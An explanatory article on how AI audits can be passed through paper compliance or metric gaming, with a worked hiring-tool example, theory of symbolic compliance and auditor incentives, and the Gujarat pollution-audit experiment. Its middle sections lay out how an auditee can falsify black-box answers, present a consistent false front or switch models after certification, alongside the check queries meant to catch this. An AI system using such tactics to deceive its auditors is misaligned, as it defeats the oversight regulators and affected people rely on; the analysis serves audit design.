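# Paper compliance and metric gaming in AI audits, and how evidence-sufficiency checks respond

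## What an AI audit checks and what it accepts as proof

An AI audit is a systematic examination of an AI system, or of the organisation that builds or uses it, against criteria fixed beforehand. Some organisations undergo audits because the law requires it, others because they want a certificate or a way to reassure customers. Regulators, insurers, investors and buyers rely on the result because few of them can inspect the system themselves.

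That reliance can go wrong in two ways. In paper compliance, an organisation passes because its paperwork is in order, although nobody has looked at how its system behaves. In metric gaming, it improves the number the auditor measures without changing the underlying behaviour. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026), a proposal for licensing AI systems before use, describes the two as "dominant failure modes in contemporary AI auditing", but gives no count of cases.

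### The parts of an audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a process in which a qualified party examines what an organisation does, records, builds and claims, and then vouches that its statements are accurate or that it meets the relevant standards. The paper distinguishes two activities within an audit. Verification checks whether a specific claim is true, such as whether the company tested this version. Evaluation measures or describes what a system or organisation is like, such as how far its scores differ between men and women.

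The organisation under examination is the *auditee*, and it often pays the *auditor*. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) sort auditors by their relationship to the auditee. An internal auditor works for the auditee, an external auditor is an outsider under contract with it, and a third-party auditor, such as a regulator or a journalist, has no such contract. Brundage and colleagues use "third party" more broadly, to include outside firms that the auditee pays.

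The *criteria* are the conditions the auditee has to meet. Drawing on their experience of auditing hiring software, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues argue in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) that each criterion should be verifiable or observable, so that an auditor can reach an unambiguous opinion from obtainable evidence. *Evidence* is whatever the auditor uses to form that opinion. The *conclusion* is a determination such as pass or fail. Lam and colleagues use this to distinguish an audit from a risk assessment, which ends in an open-ended list of risks. A careful report also gives an assurance level, which states how confident the auditor is in the conclusion, given the access and evidence behind it.

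An auditor can gather evidence in two ways. In direct assessment, the auditor tests the system or interviews the people it affects. In indirect verification, the auditee tests the system and submits the results, and the auditor judges their quality. Lam and colleagues' procedure uses indirect verification. The auditor first scopes the system, then reviews the auditee's documents and forms a preliminary opinion. The auditor then checks whether the evidence is true, for instance by reading official communication logs or watching the auditee re-run a bias calculation. An auditor who skips this last check is relying entirely on the auditee's own account.

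### Documents, processes and behaviour

An auditor can examine documents, processes and the AI system's behaviour. Documents include policies, risk registers (lists of foreseeable harms, usually with a person responsible for each) and model cards (short summaries of a system's purpose, test results and limits). Processes are what people or machines are supposed to do under those documents, and the auditor checks whether they did it. Behaviour is what the system does in tests and in use.

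Older kinds of assessment have a similar division. Ross and Pillitteri (2024), in *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguish specifications (documents), activities (what people do, such as running backups), mechanisms (safeguards inside the hardware and software) and the individuals involved. Assessors can examine, interview and test. To check a limit on administrator accounts, for example, they might read the access policy, talk to the administrators and try out the software meant to enforce the limit. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) gives prosecutors three questions about a company's compliance programme: whether it is well designed, whether the company applies it in good faith with adequate resources, and whether it works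 in practice. The match with AI audits is rough, since a safeguard can work as designed inside a system that treats people badly.

For example, a retail chain might buy software that scores job applications from 0 to 100 and lists the applicants for its recruiters, highest score first, twenty to a page.

Suppose the first auditor looks at documents. The chain has a fairness policy that requires a recruiter to read every application scoring below 40 before the chain rejects it. Its risk register lists a named manager for the bias entry. In the model card, the vendor reports that it tested the tool for sex bias and found nothing of concern. The documents are signed and cover every required heading, so the chain passes.

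A second auditor wants to know whether anyone did these things. She asks for the operational log, which the software records automatically during real use, and finds that 9,000 applications scored below 40 last quarter and that recruiters opened 400 of them. She also asks for the empirical evaluation report behind the model card. This report should give the tests' method, data and results, and the version tested. The vendor produces one for a version it retired fourteen months ago. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, warns in *The EU AI Act Has Teeth. Now Comes the Hard Part* that a control may still exist on paper after the system underneath it has changed.

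The third auditor tests the tool's behaviour. He starts with a black-box audit, in which he chooses the inputs and sees only the system's answers. He submits pairs of applications that are identical except for one line, which mentions a year away from work to care for a child. Applications with that line score eleven points lower. He then looks at how the tool is used. The chain interviewed 200 of the 1,000 men who applied and 120 of the 1,000 women. The tool fails on behaviour, though every document the first auditor saw is still in order.

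These two findings about behaviour support different conclusions. Cen and Alur favour black-box access as the minimum for any audit, partly because an auditor can attribute the answers definitively to the AI system. The eleven points can be attributed to the tool in this way. The interview figures reflect the effects of both the tool and the recruiters, and he would need more work to separate them, but they describe what happened to real applicants, which invented applications cannot do.

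Real checklists mix the three objects and often accept documents as proof. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework*, updated in May 2025, is Singapore's checklist for responsible AI. Companies can fill it in themselves, and external auditors can also use it. It has eleven principles, and each item under them consists of a desired outcome, a process for reaching it and evidence that the process took place. Two of the eleven fairness checks call for results from technical testing tools, and the other nine accept documents. For five of those nine, the documents are meant to be records of testing rather than policy papers, but the wording doesn't always require such records. Under one of the five, a company should test how well its training data represents each group of users, but the evidence required is that it has established "a strategy or a set of procedures" for checking.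 A company could supply that without having checked anything. Even in the technical fairness test for traditional AI, the system's owner chooses the fairness metric.

### Paper compliance and metric gaming

Paper compliance means that an auditee claims in its documents to meet a requirement, but nothing shows that its system or organisation does. Etoua, who proposed a method of auditing from technical evidence in 2026, uses the term for "documentation that asserts conformity without demonstrating it". American criminal lawyers have long used a similar phrase. US prosecutors give a company no credit for merely a "paper program", according to a chapter on corporate compliance by the law firm Cravath.

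The term describes the evidence, so it can apply even when the system is fine. Even if the retail chain's tool had treated men and women alike, the first auditor would have had no grounds for passing it. Ross and Pillitteri's finding "other than satisfied" can mean either that something is wrong or that the assessor could not get enough information to decide. *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* (2026), which includes a rubric for auditing AI features built into operating systems, separates these two cases and never counts missing evidence alone as proof that a control is absent.

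Metric gaming means improving the number an audit measures without improving the behaviour the number stands for. Bias audits of hiring tools commonly use the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. Suppose the audit's criteria require a ratio of at least 0.80, and the chain counts an applicant as "selected" when the tool scores the application at 40 or more. At first, 800 of 1,000 men and 600 of 1,000 women reach 40. The ratio is 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75, so the tool fails. The vendor then adds a few points to the scores of women just below the line, and 100 more of them cross it.

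| | Men (of 1,000) | Women (of 1,000) | Impact ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score of 40 or more, before the change | 800 | 600 | 0.75 |
| Score of 40 or more, after the change | 800 | 700 | 0.875 |
| Interviewed, before and after | 200 | 120 | 0.60 |

The tool now passes without anyone falsifying a figure, but the 100 women have moved to around page seventy of the recruiters' list, and recruiters stop reading long before that. Saparning describes a real-world version in which developers tune a classifier until it passes a test of demographic parity (equal rates of favourable results across groups), while it still discriminates through proxies (features that stand in for race or sex).

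An auditee can also improve its bias ratio without changing the software. Lam and colleagues note that this ratio depends on a series of discretionary decisions, which they call "choice moments". The auditee decides what counts as the tool, which dataset to use, where demographic information comes from and which outcome counts as positive. If the chain had counted interviews from the start, its ratio would have been 0.60. Lam and colleagues therefore require the auditee to justify its choice of outcome, so that an auditor with the right training can judge whether, say, interview rates or hiring rates are more appropriate.

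Asking for a test report quickly exposes paper compliance, because nobody has measured anything. It does little about metric gaming, where the auditee has shaped the measurement in its favor and will usually have an excellent test report. The arithmetic may even be perfect. The auditor has to ask what the number leaves out, and in the hiring case only the interview records would show this.

### Fraud, selective reporting and weak rules

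Neither term implies that anyone lied. The retail chain might have received its clean audit in any of three ways, and each needs a different remedy.

The auditee might have committed fraud by writing up a bias test that nobody ran or by editing the log. To detect forged or altered evidence, Saparning proposes that the auditee register a hash of each file, which is a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents. If anyone changes the file later, its hash will no longer match the registered one. This protects a record only after it is registered and cannot show that the test took place, so to catch an invented test the auditor also needs to re-run the work or see the raw data. Brundage and colleagues distinguish ruling out error from ruling out deception. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the auditee only at the highest of their four assurance levels, and in January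 2026 they judged the top two levels not yet feasible.

Or the chain might have reported selectively, running five genuine tests and handing over only the best. Brundage and colleagues note that people who work from public information generally cannot tell whether a company has softened or withheld its negative findings. Hashes would not reveal the omission, since every file is authentic. Saparning's answer is to fix the required kinds of evidence in advance, which stops an auditee from leaving out a whole category. The chain could still submit only its best test unless the rule also covered every test run.

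The remaining possibility is that the chain complied honestly with a weak rule. The rule required a fairness policy, and the chain wrote one. More evidence or penalties won't fix this; whoever wrote the rule has to change it. Auditors can sometimes check more than a rule requires. Lam and colleagues found that New York City's hiring law explicitly required only a statistical comparison between groups. They added criteria on governance and risk assessment to their own audits, but other auditors working under the same law didn't have to.

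### The case for documents

It would be easy to conclude that auditors should ignore paperwork and test systems. There are good reasons for them not to.

Lam and colleagues observe that many organisations depend on dozens or even hundreds of algorithms, and an auditor can cover far more of them by reviewing documentation of the auditee's own tests than by starting from scratch. They also argue that auditors who run the tests themselves may lack the independence to judge how rigorous those tests were. This argument seems weaker, because the auditee has an even larger stake in the result, and Lam and colleagues concede that direct assessment may guard better against rubber-stamping.

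Documents also make it possible to trace who is responsible. The governance criteria of Lam and colleagues require the auditee to have a party accountable for bias risks, define that party's duties and show that the party carried them out before the audit. The accountable party must also have real influence over changes to the product. In the hiring case, the 8,600 unopened applications count as a breach because there is a written policy. Without it, the second auditor would have a log of how recruiters spend their time but no commitment to compare it with.

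Most importantly, an auditor often cannot know what to test until someone has written down how the system works and what might go wrong. Lam and colleagues describe a hiring interface that shows candidates in pages, where those on the first page are much more likely to hear from a recruiter. An auditor who only submits applications and reads the scores could miss this, but one who finds it in the auditee's risk assessment knows to ask whether the bias metric accounts for page position. Cen and Alur support black-box access but accept that it reveals nothing about developers' intentions and cannot establish whether they follow good practice. Security assessors also use the organisation's own system security plan to help decide what to examine.

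Test results can be unfair to an auditee as well. The Department of Justice lets prosecutors credit a well-run compliance programme that focuses on the highest risks, even if it failed to prevent an offence. A single bad outcome is poor evidence about a control that works most of the time, and records of how people operated the control help auditors judge it.

The main response in audit design to paper compliance and metric gaming is to keep the documents but give them less weight on their own. An evidence-sufficiency check, a term from Saparning, is a rule that withholds or limits a score until the auditee supplies evidence of a stated kind and quality. The score the auditee receives after the check is its credited score, as opposed to the score it claims.

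## Theory: why an auditee can pass without behaving well

### Auditing as ritual

Michael Power's *The Audit Society* (1997) describes how auditing grew rapidly in Britain and North America from the early 1980s, spreading beyond company accounts to medicine, teaching, technology and the environment. Its subtitle is *Rituals of Verification*, where a ritual is a procedure whose performance reassures people whether or not it uncovers anything.

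Academics and practitioners have criticised these audits for decades, yet the audits have kept multiplying, partly because law requires some of them and partly because auditing stands for transparency and rational control, which few people want to oppose in public. Power (2019), in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, adds an explanation from inside the organisation, based on the audit trail, the chain of records that lets an outsider trace a reported figure back to its origin. People who produce these records every day come to treat them as the facts of performance, even when they know how much the records leave out. The organisation also sets up control systems and reporting lines to give auditors something to inspect, which the auditors then inspect. An AI developer that starts a risk register because auditors ask for one becomes easier to audit, but its system may be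 no safer.

Power treats auditing as a trade-off, not as harmful in itself. An organisation that has to report on diversity, for example, has to start counting, so managers can see and act on something nobody had recorded before. Other scholars doubt his theory as a whole. In *There is no such thing as audit society*, Maltby grants that Power's terms have had extraordinary success but disputes the thesis. The theory is also hard to use as evidence, because it explains how auditing could persist without working but gives no estimate of how often it fails.

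### Symbolic compliance

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied a similar process with much better data. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 and related statutes banned discrimination at work but didn't specify what employers had to set up to comply. Employers responded with equal opportunity offices, antidiscrimination policies and grievance procedures. *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) describes how these structures signalled attention to the law while employers often kept them apart from daily practice, for instance by giving a compliance officer no real authority. This pattern is called symbolic compliance. None of the statutes required the structures, yet lawyers and then judges came to accept them as proof that an employer had obeyed the law. Edelman calls this legal endogeneity, meaning that regulated organisations end up defining compliance.

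In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) tested the theory on a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. Trained law students recorded whether each judge "deferred" to a structure, meaning the judge inferred from its existence that no discrimination took place, without scrutinising whether it was adequate. Deference rose over the period. It was most likely when plaintiffs lacked clout and when the legal theory depended on something nobody could observe, such as the employer's intent. The second finding matters for AI audits because the auditor often can't observe the behaviour in question and has a policy to read instead.

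In *Leopold v. Baccarat*, an employer defended itself against a harassment claim by pointing to its complaint procedure. The procedure required the employee to report first to her immediate supervisor, who was the alleged harasser, and it promised no protection against retaliation. The court acknowledged the problem but still found for the employer, on the ground that "any reasonable policy will do". In *McDowell v. Mississippi Power & Light*, the employer blamed its antinepotism rule for denying a woman a promotion. The court instead checked how the employer had used the rule, found that it had often ignored it for men whose wives worked there, and ruled for the plaintiff.

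Krieger and colleagues analysed the same 1,024 opinions. On average, judges deferred to 0.40 structures per opinion and scrutinised 0.42, so they accepted about half of these structures without scrutiny. Where they deferred, employers were much more likely to win outright, even after the researchers controlled for the judge's politics, the plaintiff's race and sex, the type of claim and the year. But this correlation could also arise if judges who had already decided for the employer cited its policies to justify the decision. The coders also couldn't know which employers had really discriminated, so the figures don't measure how often judges decided wrongly.

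Some structures change behaviour. Krieger and colleagues cite earlier research in which setting goals and timetables for hiring or promoting women and minorities, and holding the organisation accountable for meeting them, increased their numbers in management, while diversity training did little. *Let's Talk* (2019), a review of Edelman's book *Working Law*, lists the conditions that favour symbolic compliance: ambiguous law, a lack of clear outcome measures, and legal intermediaries who interpret the rules for organisations. AI audits often meet at least the first two. Singapore's checklist, for example, leaves the choice of fairness metric to the system's owner. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019) raises the question of when a symbolic structure might become effective, which Edelman left for later research.

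### Who pays the auditor

Unlike judges, auditors often depend for their income on the company they are judging. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* points out that companies hire, pay and sometimes fire the auditors who are supposed to serve their shareholders.

An auditor can have a financial reason to pass a client that should fail. Suppose, using invented figures, that the auditor earns $200,000 a year from a client it expects to keep for five years, and that the client will leave if it fails. A false pass carries a 2% chance of a $10 million lawsuit. An honest fail costs the auditor $1 million in lost fees, while a false pass costs $200,000 on average. Damage to the auditor's reputation could make the false pass more expensive than the honest fail, but only if outsiders learn that the pass was false, and they may never do so if they have no other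 view of the system.

Psychologists who have studied conflicts of interest think a compromised auditor is usually biased rather than deliberately dishonest. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, describe a process of "moral seduction" in which professionals often don't notice how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, compared what people stated publicly with what they judged privately. Affiliation with an interested party shifted both, even when participants had clear incentives to be objective, which suggests that they believed their own biased assessments.

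If that's right, heavier penalties will have less effect than the calculation implies, because an auditor who sincerely finds the client's evidence adequate doesn't feel at risk. *The Challenge of Auditor Independence*, a statement on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's website, criticises regulators for treating the problem as intentional corruption. At the time, some of the largest accounting firms earned up to 70% of their revenue from consulting and other services. Correcting sincere bias requires changing the relationship between auditor and client, for example by changing who chooses and pays the auditor, as a trial in the Indian state of Gujarat did.

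### When a document counts as evidence

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence, lets an auditor calculate how little documents prove. In an invented example, 600 of 1,000 firms comply with a requirement and 400 don't. Before seeing any evidence, an auditor should be 60% confident that a given firm complies.

Suppose 600 of 1,000 firms comply, and an auditor asks each firm for a written policy. If 98% of the compliant firms (588) and 95% of the non-compliant firms (380) can show one, about 61% of the 968 firms with a policy comply. The auditor has learned almost nothing, because 60% of all the firms comply. Now suppose there is a test that 90% of the compliant firms (540) and 20% of the non-compliant firms (80) pass. The probability that a firm that passes is compliant is 540/620, or about 87%.

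| Evidence | Compliant firms that have it | Non-compliant firms that have it | Belief if the firm has it | Belief if it doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written policy | 98% | 95% | 61% | 38% |
| Passed test | 90% | 20% | 87% | 16% |

The starting odds of compliance are 600 to 400, or 1.5. Evidence multiplies these odds by the pass rate among compliant firms divided by the pass rate among non-compliant ones. This ratio is 98/95 = 1.03 for the policy and 90/20 = 4.5 for the test. Ten documents like the policy would raise the auditor's confidence only to about 67%, and it would take 49 of them to match the single test. Even this assumes that the documents are independent, and in practice one consultant may write them all in the same week.

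The last column shows why it still makes sense to ask for the policy, since asking is an easy way to catch careless firms. A firm that can't produce one deserves some suspicion, but only 32 of the 1,000 firms are in that position.

The formula applies equally to documents and tests. A document can be strong evidence if a non-compliant firm would find it hard to produce, and a detailed operational log covering months of real use may qualify. Neither a test that every firm passes nor a policy that every firm has can distinguish compliant firms from non-compliant ones. Edelman's history fits this well. As employers copied one another's policies, having a policy became weaker evidence about an employer, yet judges deferred to such structures more often.

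If payment inclines an auditor to see a client's evidence in the best light, the auditor will pass more of the non-compliant firms, so the 20% rises and a pass is weaker evidence of compliance.

### Goodhart's law

The 20% can also rise because the firms learn. In the 1970s, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked of monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. This became known as Goodhart's law, and the popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

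In the example, the test was informative because few non-compliant firms could pass it. Once a certificate depends on the test, those firms study it. If 70% of them pass without changing their behaviour, 280 non-compliant firms pass alongside 540 compliant ones, and the auditor's confidence after a pass drops from 87% to about 66%. At 90%, non-compliant firms pass as often as compliant ones, so the auditor learns nothing from a pass, even though the test has not changed and every score is genuine. Power notes that critics of auditing have documented this kind of gaming and also goal displacement, in which attention shifts from the organisation's purpose to what it has to report.

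How quickly a measure decays depends on how easily a firm can change the number without changing its behaviour. In the hiring example, the vendor only had to add a few points to the scores of 100 women. Interview rates would have been harder to manipulate, because the obvious way to raise them is to interview more women. A determined chain could still hold interviews with no intention of hiring anyone, so a measure closer to the outcome is harder to game but not impossible.

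### Changing a few answers

Instead of changing its paperwork or its product, an auditee can change only the answers it gives the auditor. Computer scientists have worked out how much of this manipulation a black-box fairness audit can withstand. They usually measure fairness by the demographic parity gap, which is one group's rate of favourable decisions minus the other's.

Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) ask in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* how many answers an auditee has to falsify to pass. Suppose a regulator sends the hiring-tool vendor 400 applications, half from men and half from women, and tolerates a gap of up to 0.10 between their selection rates. The tool selects 160 of the 200 men (0.80) and 138 of the 200 women (0.69), so the gap is 0.11 and the tool fails. If the vendor reports two of the rejected women as selected, the women's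 rate becomes 140/200 = 0.70, the gap falls to 0.10, and the tool passes.

The general rule follows from the fact that one changed answer moves one group's rate by 1 divided by the size of that group. The largest step available is therefore 1/n_min, where n_min is the size of the smaller group. If the true gap is d and the tolerance is e, the auditee has to change at least

(d − e) × n_min

answers, rounded up. In the example this is 0.01 × 200 = 2.

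The vendor's ability to pass by falsifying two answers in 400 is less serious than it sounds, because chance alone typically moves the measured gap by about 0.04 in samples of this size. Even an entirely honest audit couldn't distinguish 0.11 from 0.10. To hide a serious gap, such as 0.30, which is 0.20 over the tolerance, the vendor would have to falsify 40 answers, a tenth of the total.

Fooling an audit takes fewer false answers when the group is small. If only 40 of the 400 applications came from women, the same 0.20 would take as few as eight. An audit is therefore easiest to fool about the groups with the fewest people in the sample, and a representative sample makes this easier for a small minority because it includes few of its members.

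The auditor's defence is to plant some check queries, for which it already knows the tool's true answer. It might have obtained that answer earlier by posing as an ordinary customer. If the vendor falsifies the answer to any of these, the auditor has caught it. Godinot and colleagues give the probability of this as

1 − (1 − qm/n)^k

where n is the number of queries in the audit, m the number of falsified answers, k the number of check queries, and q the chance that the vendor fails to recognise a check query as one. The reasoning is short. A given check query exposes the vendor with probability q × m/n, so it fails to do so with probability 1 − qm/n, and all k of them fail with that probability raised to the power k.

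With n = 400 and q = 0.8, two falsified answers make qm/n equal to 0.004, and 40 make it 0.08:

| Check queries (k) | Chance of detection, m = 2 | Chance of detection, m = 40 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.4% | 8% |
| 3 | 1.2% | 22% |
| 5 | 2.0% | 34% |
| 50 | 18% | 98% |

A few check queries are nearly useless against a small correction and mediocre against a large one. Fifty would expose the large one almost every time, but each needs a reliable true answer, and the researchers say that large numbers of them are often impractical or too costly. To be 95% sure of catching two falsified answers, the auditor would need about 750 check queries, more than the 400 queries in the whole audit. The researchers propose hiding the audit queries in a larger set, which forces the auditee to falsify more answers.

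They also applied the formulas to real datasets, simulating an auditee that hides half of its gap. Detection was most likely for racial disparities in COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending in which the gap was large. It was least likely in a dataset of online hate speech in which the smaller group made up about 8% of the sample. There the auditee needed only six or seven false answers among about 18,000, and even 50 check queries would rarely have found one.

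### A consistent false front

An auditor who has no check queries or other outside information, and who must work through a single interface that the auditee provides for the audit, cannot detect any manipulation that meets the fairness threshold. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues prove this in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*.

In the proof, the auditee knows the queries and the metric. If its real model passes, it answers honestly. If the real model fails, it looks for another set of answers that would pass. If no such set exists, every possible model fails on those queries, and the audit can't separate good auditees from bad ones. If one exists, the auditee gives those answers. It can keep them consistent with each other, so that they match the answers a fair model would have given.

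A fair model and an unfair model behind a misleading interface thus produce the same record. More queries don't help the auditor tell them apart, because the longer record is equally compatible with both. Statistical analysis doesn't help either, since any internal trick shows up only as changed answers, and the auditor has nothing to compare them with. The auditor can therefore reach a sound conclusion about the interface, but not about the system that people use.

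This qualifies Cen and Alur's point that black-box access lets an auditor attribute the answers to the AI system. The attribution holds only if the system answering the auditor is the one that serves the public, and the auditor can't establish that from the answers alone. The auditor also needs information about the system that the auditee doesn't control, such as a second source of data for comparison.

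### Changing the model after the audit

An auditee might also answer every query honestly and switch to another model once it has its certificate. Researchers usually require only that the new model repeat the old answers on every input the auditor tried, because the auditor could ask again. The new model can answer differently on any other input, so the auditor has to choose queries that leave as little room as possible for a harmful switch.

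How much room remains depends on how flexible the model is. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, measure it by taking all the models that agree with the recorded answers and finding the difference between the largest and the smallest parity gap among them. A gap can run from −1 to +1, so the difference can't exceed 2. For a class of models that can reproduce any pattern of answers at all, they prove that it equals

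2 − (share of group A queried + share of group B queried).

The formula depends on how many queries the auditor makes to each group, not on which people the auditor picks. If the model is completely flexible, its answer for one applicant carries no information about its answer for the next, so no applicant is especially revealing. An auditor who chooses each query based on earlier answers therefore gets the same guarantee as one who picks the same number of people from each group at random.

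The guarantee is poor. After the vendor's adjustment, the hiring tool selects 800 of 1,000 men and 700 of 1,000 women. If the auditor queries 200 men and 200 women, the remaining room is 2 − (0.2 + 0.2) = 1.6. To reduce it to 0.1, the auditor would have to query 95% of all applicants.

Real models aren't completely flexible, and experiments with them are more encouraging. Godinot and colleagues tried four kinds of model on three datasets, querying a tenth of the data each time. On the two larger datasets, simple models such as linear ones left little room for manipulation. On the smallest, with 395 students, even simple models could fit the data closely and became hard to audit. Tree-based models could be far more flexible, and on two of the datasets their room for manipulation came close to the maximum of 2. The auditee's choice of model can therefore determine how useful a black-box audit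 is.

Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, put a number on the harm that can follow. They ask how far a company can widen its gap after the audit, if the auditor has chosen the best possible queries. The answer is at least

(N − B) / s_max

or zero if B is larger than N. B is the auditor's budget of queries, and s_max is the size of the larger group. N counts the people whose outcomes the company could reverse to make the gap wider: members of the favoured group whom the model rejects, and members of the other group whom it accepts.

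In the hiring example, these are the 200 rejected men and the 700 selected women, so N = 900. With 400 queries, the bound is (900 − 400)/1,000 = 0.50. The vendor could pass with a gap of 0.10 and later run a tool with a gap of 0.60, and repeating every audit query would not reveal the change. The bound is exact when the two groups are the same size, as they are here.

To keep the gap from growing by more than 0.50, the auditor has to use all 400 queries on those 900 people, since each query fixes one outcome that the company could otherwise reverse. A random sample would on average include only 180 of them, and the gap could then grow by 0.72. This is consistent with the theorem that careful selection is no better than random sampling, because the range of possible gaps is 1.6 wide in either case. An auditor who chooses queries carefully can shift that range, leaving more room for discrimination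 against men and less for discrimination against women, but the resulting sample is unrepresentative. Verma and colleagues prove a second bound for auditors whose sample must also estimate the current gap accurately. This bound adds a term to the first.

They then tested logistic regression and small neural networks on data about students, credit and reoffending. The gap these models could produce was always smaller than the theoretical figure, because no real model could produce every pattern of answers the theory allows. Larger budgets reduced the gap but did not eliminate it. Choosing queries near the model's dividing line between yes and no worked better than choosing at random, especially for the neural networks.

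### How pessimistic the assumptions are

These results describe the most an auditee could do, and several of their assumptions are deliberately worst-case. They assume that the auditee recognises every audit query and can falsify any answer. In some papers, it also sees all the queries before answering the first. In the theorems about switching models, it can adopt any pattern of answers.

Verma and colleagues go further and assume that the company wants the widest possible gap, which hardly any company does. A hiring tool that turned down every woman outside the audit sample would be useless to its customers and soon attract attention. An auditee more plausibly wants to keep an accurate or profitable model that happens to be unfair, and that goal leaves it much less freedom.

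Other assumptions favour the auditor. The auditor knows which group each person belongs to, though real auditors often have to guess. It can also repeat its queries after the audit, which many certification schemes may never do. If nobody repeats them, the company doesn't even have to keep giving the same answers.

The theorems mostly concern yes-or-no decisions and parity between two groups. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) explains that parity is especially easy to game because it depends only on who gets a favourable decision, not on whether the decision was right. An auditee can therefore falsify answers without having to make each one plausible. None of this work estimates how many auditees cheat.

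### What private knowledge restores

An auditor who knows something about the right answers can check a tool's answers for plausibility as well as parity. A tool that suddenly selects unqualified women to balance its figures would then look odd. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues describe this knowledge as a set of models the auditor could reasonably expect to find. To pass, the auditee has to show the auditor a model that is both fair and in this set.

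This gives no protection if the auditee knows the set, because the auditee can pick a fair model from inside it. An auditor who checks answers against a public benchmark has this problem, since the auditee can download the benchmark too.

The auditor does better with a private dataset of cases whose correct answers are known. It sends only the cases to the auditee and raises the alarm if too many of the replies disagree with the correct answers. An unfair auditee therefore risks giving a wrong answer each time it changes one to achieve parity. The chance of detection depends on the dataset. If the correct answers show a gap between the groups, moving towards parity increases the auditee's disagreement with them and may take it past the alarm threshold. If the correct answers are already balanced, the auditee's false answers are no further from them than an honest model's might be, and under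 the paper's assumptions the chance of detection falls to zero.

The researchers tried this on US census data about employment and on photographs of celebrities. To simulate a cheating auditee, they took four standard methods for making unfair models fair and applied them only to the answers the auditor would see. The software an honest firm would use to repair its model is also close to the best software for faking the repair. The simulated auditees could hide differences of 10 to 20 percentage points, often the model's entire gap.

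The researchers then raised the number of audit queries from 100 to 5,000 and measured how much unfairness an auditee could hide without setting off the alarm. That amount fell to zero in one of four set-ups, where the task was to tell whether the person in a photograph was smiling. This is easy enough that good models nearly always agree, so the auditor could set a strict threshold. In the other three set-ups, honest models made more mistakes and the threshold had to allow for them, so an auditee could still hide some unfairness even in the largest audits.

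Hiring is probably one of the harder cases. Experienced recruiters disagree about whom to interview, so an auditor would have to allow a good deal of disagreement before calling it manipulation. The auditor's advantage also shrinks with each audit, because the auditee sees the test cases and can work out likely answers before the auditor uses the same set again.

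## Controlled experiments on auditors and on AI models under test

Theorems about manipulated audits describe what an auditee could get away with. To find out what auditors and AI systems do, researchers have to change the conditions of an audit or test and measure the difference. The best experiment on auditors comes from pollution control. The AI experiments cover public leaderboards and language models under test.

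### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited in three seasons of the year, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the state regulator. The safeguards were strict on paper. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify an auditor for false reports. Yet plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

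Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a reform with the regulator's help. Of the 473 plants in two industrial regions that qualified for this kind of audit, they randomly assigned 233 to the reform for two years and left 240 under the old system.

For the 233 plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them all a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges then repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks, measuring the same pollutants at the same spot. In the second year, the researchers tied pay to accuracy, so the half of the auditors whose readings came closest to these "backchecks" earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

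Late in the second year, the engineers also backchecked some of the plants under the old system, whose auditors did not know this might happen. The legal limit for airborne dust was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and auditors reported that 93% of these plants were within it. They reported 73% as between three quarters of the limit and the limit. The engineers found only 19% in that range and 59% over the limit.

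The backcheck readings were scattered widely on both sides of the limit, which suggests that the cluster of reported readings just below it came from false reporting. The cluster alone wouldn't prove this, because cleaning costs money and a plant might clean its emissions just enough to stay legal. But if plants had done that, the backcheck readings would have clustered just below the limit too.

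| | Old system | Reform |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Auditors' dust readings at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Backcheck dust readings in the same band | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | 5% |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Under the old system, about 56% of backcheck readings were within the limit, but auditors reported about 85% as within it. Even if auditors passed every compliant reading, only 56/85, or 66%, of their passes were correct, so a clean report could raise the regulator's confidence in compliance from 56% to at most 66%. Under the reform, the same calculation gives an increase from about 62% to as much as 92%.

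Some firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and fifteen in the second. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm only with itself, it was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant under the reform, which suggests that the reform did more than attract honest auditors. This fits poorly with the theory of moral seduction, in which auditors don't notice their own bias. An auditor who sells a report for less than the measurements cost presumably knows that some of the readings are invented. Sincere bias may matter more where the evidence leaves room for judgement, as it often does in AI audits.

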